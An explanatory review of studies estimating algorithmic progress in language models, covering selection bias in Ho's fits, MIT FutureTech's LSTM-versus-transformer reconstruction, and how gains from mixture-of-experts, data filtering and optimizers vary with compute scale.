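Whitfill works through a simplified case in which models have so many parameters that only data limits them, and there is no irreducible loss. Taking logarithms gives

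ln L = ln B − β ln D − βq × t − βε

where ε measures how far a laboratory's methods are above or below the average for that year. Nobody observes ε, so the fit leaves out the last term. This does no harm if ε is unrelated to D, since it then acts as random noise. If the two are correlated, the estimates of β and q are both wrong, and collecting more models of the same kind doesn't help.

The size of the error depends on two quantities. One is c, the yearly growth in ln D. The other, k, is the covariance between ln D and ε, divided by the variance in ln D that remains after accounting for the year. With a large sample, Whitfill's result can be written as

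estimated β = β(1 + k)

estimated q = q − (q + c) × k/(1 + k)

If datasets grow over time and k is above −1, the error in q has the opposite sign to k. When better laboratories use more data, the fit attributes too much of the yearly fall in loss to growing datasets and too little to algorithms, so its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. When better laboratories use less data, the estimate is too high.

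Larger datasets could plausibly go with either better or worse methods. A company with a strong data-engineering team is likely to have both large datasets and good methods. But a company with much better methods than its rivals might be able to release the leading model with less data, and it would have no reason to collect more if it only cared about leading.

Whitfill ran a simulation to see how large the error could be. The simulation used the real dataset sizes and dates from the study by Ho's group, and generated artificial losses with a known rate of progress of 45% a year, about half the rate the group had found for data. Whitfill varied the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data, and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each value.

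| Correlation between quality and data | True rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% a year | 16.5% a year |
| −0.5 | 45% a year | 93% a year |

A moderate correlation was therefore enough to more than double the rate or cut it by almost two-thirds. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories differ within a year. Whitfill had to assume this, and warns against taking the figures too seriously.

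### Is the rate overstated ninefold?

One piece of evidence suggests that the error makes the estimated rate of progress too high. In controlled experiments such as those behind the Chinchilla law, researchers vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed, so selection can't affect the exponent. Those experiments give a β of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the preprint by Ho's group. The rate of progress is the yearly coefficient divided by the exponent, so if the true exponent is about nine times larger, the rate is about nine times lower, or roughly 10% a year for data instead of 90%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

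Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4×10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Over most of that range, the original Chinchilla law and an earlier scaling law with a much smaller exponent have similar slopes, so it is hard to tell them apart using these data.

The corrected Chinchilla constants show how this can happen. With 20 tokens per parameter, they predict a loss of 2.86 at 10^19 FLOP and 2.27 at 10^21. The part of the loss above E falls in proportion to C^−0.18, but the whole loss falls only as about C^−0.05. A formula without E is fitted to the whole loss, so its exponents come out small even if there is no selection.

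Ho and colleagues gave little weight to the missing E as a separate explanation, because adding it to their formula barely changed the exponents. But this check is not very informative, because the fit put E at about zero for WikiText-103, which makes the new formula almost the same as the old one. Human writing can't be perfectly predictable, so the data were more likely too noisy for the fit to detect E.

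If the missing E is the main cause of the gap, the ninefold correction is wrong. Leaving out E shrinks the yearly coefficient and the exponent by about the same proportion, because both then describe changes in the whole loss. The rate of progress is the ratio of the two, so it changes much less than either.

Selection can't account for the whole gap in any case, at least in the simplified model. The two formulas for the errors imply that

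estimated β × (estimated q + c) = β × (q + c)

because each side is the average yearly fall in ln L, which the data show directly. The simulation results imply that c is about 0.95, meaning that training datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year. Putting in 0.04 and 0.90 on the left and 0.37 on the right gives a true q of about −0.75. Methods would have become less than half as efficient with data every year, which is absurd. Simply dividing by nine avoids this result only because it treats the yearly coefficient as correct, when selection would distort that too.

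So the ninefold figure is a poor estimate of the bias. The objection still holds, because nobody knows the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of compute or data, and the simulation shows that a plausible correlation could change the rate by a factor of two or more in either direction.

### Ho's response and possible remedies

Ho accepted the criticism in the 2026 article for Epoch AI, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and the assumption that all laboratories have equally good software "clearly false". Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, but fixing it changed the numbers only slightly. The article now gives the study's result as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×.

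Ho still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. Ho's best guess is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is higher than the 2024 study's result, but it also covers post-training, the later stages of training that the study left out. The main argument is that several approaches all point to fast progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three such estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months.

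The agreement among these three figures is weaker evidence than it seems. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Whitfill argues that selection can affect almost any estimate based on models that laboratories chose to train, so several such estimates could agree and still share the same error.

Whitfill proposes two remedies. The first is to run experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm at random, or at least set both themselves. If they train old and new methods at the same series of compute budgets, knowing which method is better can't influence how much compute each gets. The second is to find what economists call an instrument, something that changes how much compute a laboratory uses but is unrelated to the quality of its methods. A delayed chip delivery might qualify, if delays were equally likely to affect good and bad laboratories.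 Comparing models before and after such delays would show the effect of compute alone. But this would require many such events, and companies would have to disclose how much compute they used, which they increasingly don't.

Experiments are the more practical option, and Ho and Whitfill now agree that they are needed. Their joint paper, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, is about whether AI systems that do AI research could rapidly speed up their own progress. The rate of algorithmic progress is important to the answer. Gundlach and colleagues have already tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain by experiment, but at small scales they could account for less than 100× of it.

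## Retraining older language model designs at several scales

Gundlach and colleagues compared old and new language model designs to find out where the 22,000-fold gain had come from. Most of them work at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies trends in computing, and they published the study in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They trained every design on the same text and set the compute budgets themselves, so their comparison avoids the bias that Whitfill found in estimates based on laboratories' own choices. But they trained only very small models, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. A later revision of the study cut their main estimate of the total gain from 6,930× to 3,360×.

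### LSTMs and transformers

An LSTM keeps a running summary of the text in a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token, learned functions called gates control how much of the list to erase, what to add, and which parts to use for predicting the next token. Whatever the model retains about a long passage has to fit into that list.

A transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for every token in the passage. To predict the next token, it uses an operation called attention, which calculates how relevant each earlier token is and combines their numbers, weighted by relevance. It can therefore use a word 100 tokens back as easily as the previous one. During training, a transformer can also process all the tokens in a passage at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order. This makes transformers much faster on graphics processors, but counting FLOP doesn't capture this advantage.

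Gundlach and colleagues compared three designs. Their LSTM follows the best practice of 2017, just before the transformer appeared. Their Modern Transformer uses today's standard components, and their Retro Transformer is the same model with four of those components replaced by older versions.

| Component | What it does | Retro | Modern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships | GeLU | SwiGLU |
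| Normalization | Keeps signals within a stable range | LayerNorm, after each block | RMSNorm, before each block |
| Position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary |
| Learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the adjustments to the parameters as training goes on | Inverse square root | Cosine |

### What each component was worth

In the ablations, the group changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most components improved compute efficiency by less than 2×. Moving the normalization from after each block to before it gave the largest gain, 1.87×, while switching from LayerNorm to RMSNorm improved efficiency by only 9%. AdamW, the usual method for adjusting the parameters, was 1.67 times as efficient as the older and simpler SGD. Newer activation functions and position encodings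 helped a little, and the learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5%.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7×. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM directly with the Modern Transformer, the gain was only 7.9×. Some of the components probably solve the same problem. If two changes make training more stable, for example, the second helps less once the first is in place. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the old components and the new ones each worked well as a package, so putting one old component into the modern model does more harm than changing back all four.

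Multiplying a list of published improvements can overstate total progress. Dario Amodei has written that AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers" of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* multiplies three of the 10× gains to get 1,000×. That product is right only if researchers measured each gain on top of all the earlier ones. If they measured each gain separately, it is probably too high.

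The combined figure isn't very precise. Lines fitted to many training runs give 7.9×, while comparing individual runs gives 5.9×. Both are far below 22,000×. The group did not test three other kinds of improvement, but estimated their gains from published work: up to 2× for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), up to 3× for better data, and 1.68× for better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). Including all three in full raises the 7.9× to only about 80×.

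### A gain that grows with compute

The group then trained each design at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the transformers and from 1.6 million to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. It tuned the learning rate at several sizes and used a smooth curve to choose the rate for sizes in between. It trained all the models on C4, a large collection of web pages.

For each design, Gundlach and colleagues took the best loss reached at each level of compute, starting at 10^16 FLOP, and subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9. The remaining loss followed a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, given by K/C^γ, where C is compute.

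| Design | K | Scaling exponent γ |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. Putting these values into the formula for the compute-equivalent gain gives

f(C) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

where C is the compute spent on the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the Modern Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. With these rounded constants, a transformer can match an LSTM trained with 10^18 FLOP using about 26 times less compute, and an LSTM trained with 10^20 FLOP using about 93 times less.

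The transformer's measured advantage was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2017 gives about 77×. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues (2025) of 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOP. They also cite 60× from Ho and colleagues, whose published estimate for the transformer is only 9.6× at 10^25 FLOP.

The other changes showed little sign of depending on scale. Transformers trained with SGD improved with scale at nearly the same rate as those trained with AdamW, although their training was less stable. The lines for the Modern and Retro Transformers are almost parallel, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. Taken literally, that difference would mean the modern components' advantage grows by a factor of about 1.8 between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP, but Gundlach and colleagues treat the advantage as constant.

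Earlier studies disagree about whether a new design can change the exponent. Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that it differed little between designs, which supports the view that it depends mainly on the data. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did at modelling speech sounds. This independent result makes it less likely that the MIT group found different exponents only because of how it set up its LSTM.

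### Dividing compute between model size and data

The second scale-dependent change corrected a rule about how large a model should be. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's group found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, by around 3.2 times each. Later researchers traced the error to Kaplan's use of small models, a parameter count that left out the table of numbers representing each token, and a warm-up period that stayed the same length for every model.

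Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from this correction without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law was true and used it to calculate the loss of a model that followed Kaplan's rule. Then they calculated how much compute a model with the best balance would need to reach the same loss. Their formulas give these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter, Kaplan's rule | Tokens per parameter, best balance | Gain from switching |
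|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 193 | 21 | 1.5× |
| 10^19 | 23 | 32 | 1.0× |
| 10^21 | 2.8 | 50 | 1.8× |
| 10^23 | 0.34 | 78 | 7.3× |

The two rules nearly agree around 10^19 FLOP, so switching rules there gains almost nothing. Above that level, Kaplan's rule produces models that are increasingly too large for their training data. The mistake therefore wasted little compute when Kaplan's group made it, but came to waste a lot as training runs grew. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests this as one reason why nobody corrected it until 2022, along with the high cost of the large training runs needed to notice it.

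The calculation probably overstates what developers gained in practice, because they did not all follow Kaplan's rule. For GPT-3's compute, the rule gives about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The same formulas imply that a better balance of parameters and tokens would have cut the compute needed to match the real GPT-3 by about 3×, compared with 11× for the model the rule gives. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which rule many developers used.

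The study also used the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu's team had corrected in 2024. At 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the budget for the study's main result, the original constants give a gain of 3.7× and the corrected ones about 2.4×.

### How the total reaches 3,360×

The main result is an estimated total gain of 3,360× at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which the group takes as the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. The largest training runs that year used far more compute, and GPT-4 used about 1,600 times as much. The 3,360× gain is the product of three parts, apart from rounding.

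| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes whose value does not depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. The 2.6× includes the 2× that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for mixture-of-experts, which leaves only about 1.3× for the newer transformer components. The group scaled down its separate ablation results to allow for overlap between them.

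The experiments support the combined figure for the first two rows better than the split between them, which depends partly on assumptions. The group trained its Retro Transformer with a sensible balance of parameters and data, and extending the fitted lines puts that model about 1,300× ahead of the LSTM. It then calculated how much worse the transformer would have done under Kaplan's rule, which divides the 1,300× into 352× for the transformer and 3.7× for correcting the rule. If the correction was worth only 2.4×, the transformer's share rises to about 540× and the total stays the same.

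The total of 3,360× is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×, although it covers 81% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Better data and tokenizers could account for most of the difference. Including them at 3× and 1.68× would raise the total to about 17,000×, but the group left them out because it considered both estimates too uncertain.

Even a perfect match would be weak evidence that the reconstruction is right, because Ho and colleagues' published interval is so wide that almost any total would fall inside it. The two figures also cover different periods. The reconstruction starts from a 2017 LSTM, so it leaves out earlier improvements to LSTMs, while the 22,000× counts progress from 2014. The 22,000× is based on a halving time of 7.5 months, which would produce a gain of only about 780× over the six years from 2017 to 2023. The reconstruction therefore gives more progress for those years than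 the estimate it was meant to explain.

### How far the lines can be extended

Most of the 3,360× comes from extrapolating trends well beyond the experiments, in which no training run used more than about 10^18 FLOP. The first version of the study included estimates of gains at up to 10^23 FLOP, inferred from these results. Anson Ho objected to this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, pointing out that the finding about scale might itself depend on the scale of the experiments.

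The LSTM estimate requires the longest extrapolation. If an LSTM needs 1,300 times as much compute as a transformer trained with 1.3×10^22 FLOP, it needs about 1.7×10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as GPT-4 used. That is about seven orders of magnitude more than the largest runs in the study. The small models were also very weak at predicting text. At a loss of 4.4, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1%, while the loss predicted for Chinchilla corresponds to about 14%.

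Small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the estimated gain over such a wide range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller, roughly equivalent to changing the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.060 or 0.074. They kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed so that the new lines still matched the experiments there. The total gain then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the exponent without fixing any measured point, the gain ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but those lines no longer fit the experiments. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case.

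The statistical uncertainty in the fits is much smaller, at most 0.001 for any exponent. But this only measures how closely the points follow a line, and a poorly tuned model's points can follow one just as closely. The group expects larger errors from tuning, the dataset and the assumed irreducible loss. The irreducible loss seems to matter least, since trying values from 1.6 to 2.2 changed the total much less than changing the exponents did.

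The LSTM's settings are a more serious worry, because researchers have spent years tuning transformers on large web datasets but mostly stopped working on LSTMs before such datasets became common. The group took most of its LSTM settings from Melis and colleagues (2017). One LSTM setting is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. LSTM designers used it to stop the network from memorising small datasets. In the first version of the study, removing dropout lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM line, achieving the same improvement with more compute would take about eight times as much, which is as large as the whole measured gap between LSTMs and transformers at a loss of 5.3.

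A better setting that helps LSTMs equally at every size would shrink the gap without changing how fast it grows. One that helps larger LSTMs more would also slow that growth, so the growth would contribute less to the total. All the LSTMs in the main experiments had a single layer, regardless of width, while the transformers became deeper as they grew. Smaller tests gave some reason for this choice, because one layer beat two at both the smallest and the largest sizes tested and had the better exponent. But those tests stopped at about 20 million parameters, so they don't show that one layer would still be best for a model thousands of times larger.

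Short training passages could bias the result in either direction. The settings published with the first version use passages of 128 tokens, which are too short for a transformer to benefit much from its access to distant words. The same settings prevent the LSTM from learning connections that span more than 32 tokens, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

All the models learned from the same dataset, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of better data. This is a large omission, because Ho and colleagues attributed nearly all the progress they measured to gains in the productivity of data. Part of those gains may actually come from the transformer. Researchers would have to train old and new designs on both old and new datasets to find out how much.

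Readers of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also objected that the group had tested only a handful of innovations. One reader listed more than a dozen others from recent Chinese models and estimated that a newer optimizer called Muon gave a gain of about 2× by itself. One of the researchers replied that the study was meant to explain progress only up to the first half of 2023, and that many of those methods came later. The 3,360× figure therefore can't be used to estimate later gains.

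### Progress without new algorithms

If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does grow with scale, measured algorithmic progress can continue for years without any new algorithms. Suppose that developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2017 and then only increased their compute, by 4.1× a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the transformers' advantage over an LSTM with the same loss would grow by about 63% a year, even though the same models would show no algorithmic progress compared with an ordinary transformer.

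They conclude that rising compute may explain much of what earlier studies treated as a steady flow of new ideas. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubted that Ho and colleagues would have made this mistake, because their data include many transformers from different years and with different amounts of compute. If later transformers were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a statistical fit should find no progress among them. That is correct in principle, but compute and dates rise together in the data, so the fit can't reliably separate their effects. Ho has since accepted the main point about scale, despite the objection to the extrapolation.

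The effect on the yearly rate is large but uncertain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, compares two ways of measuring progress from 2017 to 2025. When compute grows as it did historically, efficiency improves 21,400×, doubling about every 7 months. When compute is fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency improves 155×, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155× comes from the switch to transformers, so progress since then would be much slower at that fixed compute.

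Both of these totals come from the first version of the study, as does the 6,930× figure for 2023 that still appears in the ICML abstract. MIT FutureTech also used the first version when it attributed 91% of the gain at 2025 levels of compute to the two scale-dependent changes. The revision affects the large totals most. At 10^18 FLOP, the revised lines imply a gain similar to the 155×, because the experiments reached about that scale and the estimate requires little extrapolation.

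Slower past progress at fixed compute does not necessarily mean slower progress in future. Forethought points out that each new level of compute may make different improvements available, so the number found at earlier levels may be a poor guide to how many remain. It also argues that larger training runs make good methods easier to recognise, because at today's scale even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by 100×. An attempt to hold back algorithmic research would therefore probably fail if training runs kept growing. But researchers who could run only small experiments might overlook a method that becomes valuable at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some such methods could even make small models worse.

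## Components whose benefit grows or shrinks with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found two changes whose value depends on scale, the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data, and treated the rest as giving the same proportional benefit at every scale. But studies of single components have found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute, while that of filtering the training data shrinks. Researchers disagree about newer optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training.

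### Mixture-of-experts

Most of a transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after the attention step. In a dense model, every token uses all of these parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with a set of networks called experts, and a small learned router sends each token to only a few of them. Training compute depends on the active parameters, the ones each token uses, so a developer can add experts with almost no increase in FLOP. The chips still have to store every expert and pass tokens between them, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

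Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts over a dense model differ by a factor of ten. Gundlach's group assumed 2× at every scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimated more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimated 20× at 10^20 FLOP, rising above 40× past 10^25. The two papers both found that the gain grows with compute, as Forethought points out.

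Tian's group, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models. It first worked out how the best learning rate, batch size and balance of model size and data change with compute, separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. Then it compared designs at budgets of up to 3×10^20 FLOP. The share of experts that each token uses mattered most, and smaller shares gave larger gains. For a design that uses 3.1% of its experts, with experts of about the best size, the fitted formula reduces to roughly

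gain = 7.2 × (C/10^22)^0.10

where C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the gain by about a quarter.

To check the prediction, the group trained two larger models on the same trillion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01, although the dense model used about seven times as much compute. The mixture-of-experts model averaged slightly higher across the benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0), but scored much lower on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0).

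At 10^20 FLOP the same formula gives a gain of about 4.5×, far below Krajewski's 20×. Tian and colleagues list three differences between the studies that might explain the gap:

- **Expert size.** They tested smaller experts than Krajewski's group did. This may explain why they found a best size while Krajewski's group found that smaller experts kept helping, but it doesn't explain a lower gain.
- **Sparsity.** Krajewski's models used only one in 64 of their experts for each token. By Tian's formula, that would raise the gain at 10^20 FLOP from 4.5× to only about 5.5×.
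- **Tuning.** Krajewski's group used the same training settings across its experiments, which may have suited the dense models less well.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made a small model train up to twice as fast by tuning only the learning rate in the settings published for GPT-3. But 5.5× and 20× differ by nearly a factor of four, so tuning may not explain the whole gap. The lower estimate has better support, because Tian's group adjusted the settings for each budget and tested its prediction on a large run. The largest model that Krajewski and colleagues trained had 3.7 billion parameters, of which fewer than 100 million were active by their formulas. Training it took around 10^20 FLOP at most, so the 40× figure is a long extrapolation.

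Clark and colleagues (2022) had reached the opposite conclusion, predicting that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models at very large sizes. They trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, but mixture-of-experts models learn more slowly at first and need more text. By Tian's formulas, the best dataset for a mixture-of-experts model at 10^22 FLOP is about 1.8 times as large as a dense model's. When the dataset is fixed, larger mixture-of-experts models fall further short of the text they need, and their advantage seems to shrink. The apparent effect of scale can therefore depend on what the experimenters hold constant.

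The choice of estimate also affects Gundlach's reconstruction of progress up to 2023. If the typical model of that year had used a design worth 7×, the total gain would rise from 3,360× to about 12,000×. Changes whose benefit doesn't vary with scale would then account for about 3% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, down from 12%.

### Sorting innovations into two classes

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to sort innovations by whether their benefits depend on scale. They call an innovation compute-independent if it gives similar gains at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it has little effect or even does harm at small scale but helps a lot with more compute.

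The group, at the University of Chicago, first estimated gains from published results. It then trained small language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, adding one innovation at a time. To calculate each gain, it divided the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach its final loss by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, the group used the modified model's best loss as the target.

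| Innovation | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture-of-experts | Dependent | 7–11× | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
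| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The last three together | Independent | not estimated | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier tokens. FlashAttention computes ordinary attention while moving less data inside the graphics processor. It doesn't reduce FLOP, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

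Sanderson and colleagues read these results as support for their two classes, because the compute-dependent methods hurt the smaller model but made little difference to the larger one. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell from 3.5× to 1.8× when the model roughly doubled in size, while by the group's definition it should have stayed about the same.

Some figures for the larger model also conflict with the method. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model (3.418 versus 3.542), so its gain should be above 1×, not 0.96×. The figure for multi-query attention has the same problem. Even if the figures were consistent, the two model sizes are too close together to establish a trend.

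Multi-query attention is also a poor test of scale because, as a critic of the study noted, it is meant to save memory and time when a model is in use. A transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. As it generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token, with a separate set for each head. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set. In the original 2019 experiments, this cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while training speed hardly changed.

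Training loss doesn't measure the memory the method saves in use at any scale, so the test is weak evidence about whether the method needs large models. Engineers can also calculate how much memory it would save in a large model without training one. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge these savings but keep the method in the compute-dependent class.

### DeepSeek-V3

The study's main practical example is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips because of US export controls. Its training took 2.788 million hours of processor time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with similar or worse performance, took 30.84 million hours on better processors. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits can slow progress but can't stop the part that comes from better algorithms.

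Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best in large models, and that a shortage of chips would therefore make such methods harder to discover and test.

The comparison is good evidence that methods other than extra compute can save a lot of processor time, but it involves only one pair of models, so it can't show how the saving depends on scale. It also can't isolate the effect of mixture-of-experts, because DeepSeek-V3 also used a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. Sanderson and colleagues use the elevenfold difference in processor time as the top of their 7–11× range, but they acknowledge such confounders and prefer the 7× figure, which comes from a comparison at equal FLOP per token. The processor time also leaves out the experiments that led to DeepSeek's methods, so it is weak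 evidence about how much research a company can do with few chips.

Josephson attributes "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative historical gain to compute-dependent innovations. Multiplying the table's published estimates gives a lower share, between 86% and 89% on a logarithmic scale. That is close to the 88% that Gundlach's group found for its two scale-dependent changes. However, both calculations rely heavily on the transformer, and the table's estimates may overlap.

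### Filtering the training data

Developers usually remove most of the text they collect from the web before training on it. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known filtered dataset, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Filtering helps when compute is scarce, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that it becomes a disadvantage with enough compute.

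One study compared training on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with training on five filtered versions of it, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. It trained models of different sizes for many passes over the text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the raw text than on four of the filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. With 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually beat all five. As compute increased, raw text went from the worst choice to the best, even though the tests measured loss on fairly clean text.

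Filtering improves the average quality of the text but leaves less of it, so a model with plenty of compute has to train on the same text repeatedly. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens. Larger models also seem better at learning from bad text without confusing it with good text. Adding documents with their words in random order hurt the 15-million-parameter model, but most amounts of such text eventually helped the 330-million-parameter model.

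The more raw text there is, the more training a model needs before raw text gives better results than filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the raw text to beat the results from a standard filter when the sample had 670 million tokens, but roughly ten passes when it had 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, 24,000 times as many as in the 10-billion-token sample. They predicted that raw text would overtake filtered text near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run.

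Filtering should therefore still help at today's scale, although its compute-equivalent gain may already be falling. Synthetic text could raise the crossover further by giving developers more clean text to train on. The experiments also covered only dense models without post-training.

### Optimizers

AdamW, the usual optimizer, adjusts each parameter separately, while newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP adjust each of a network's parameter matrices as a whole. Their inventors and other researchers have reported that these newer optimizers train models up to twice as fast as AdamW.

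Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer's settings separately. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, measured by the tokens needed to reach a given loss. The advantage of matrix-based optimizers fell from about 1.4× for the smallest models to 1.1× for the largest. A formula fitted to the results predicts that Muon, a matrix-based optimizer, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. For a given model size, though, the advantage grew with the amount of training text, so a larger training run doesn't necessarily reduce it.

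Qiu, Chen and colleagues at New York University found no such decline with model size. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), they measured a speedup of about 1.4× for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using theoretical rules to adjust the learning rate and other settings as the models grew. With incorrect rules, the speedup quickly vanished. They suspect that earlier studies found a decline because tuning large models thoroughly takes too much compute.

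Some details of the earlier study fit this explanation. Wen and colleagues used smaller models to predict the best settings for their largest ones. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but describe no such check for Muon. A small error would matter, because Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in estimated compute. By the same reasoning, a speedup of 1.4× differs from one of 1.1× by little more than 1% of the loss.

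Other results are also mixed. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Muon did less well against other optimizers as models grew, but a variant called D-Muon performed consistently. Optimizers that use only the direction of each adjustment, not its size, could beat AdamW when training small models on large batches of text, but not when training a model with 720 million parameters. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites both a study in which Muon was up to twice as efficient as AdamW and evidence that optimizer gains can disappear under the wrong settings.

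The Chinese company Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. The optimizer therefore works at that scale, but nobody has published a matching run with AdamW, so we don't know how much compute it saved. It is also unproven whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow or stays constant beyond about 1.4 billion parameters.

### Finding good methods with small tests

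Small tests can hide the value of a method that helps only at large scale. Suppose a new method has a gain of 0.7× at 10^18 FLOP, which means it wastes compute, and its gain grows as C^0.10, the rate in Tian's formula. It would break even at about 3.5×10^19 FLOP and have a gain of 4.4× at 10^26. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the optimizer ADANA, which starts behind Muon and SOAP but catches up with Muon and becomes competitive with SOAP as training gets longer.

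Small tests can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. With a small budget, they would choose heavily filtered text, which might be worse for a much larger run on the same collection. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse even during training, as the learning rate fell, so they advise comparing models only at the end of training.

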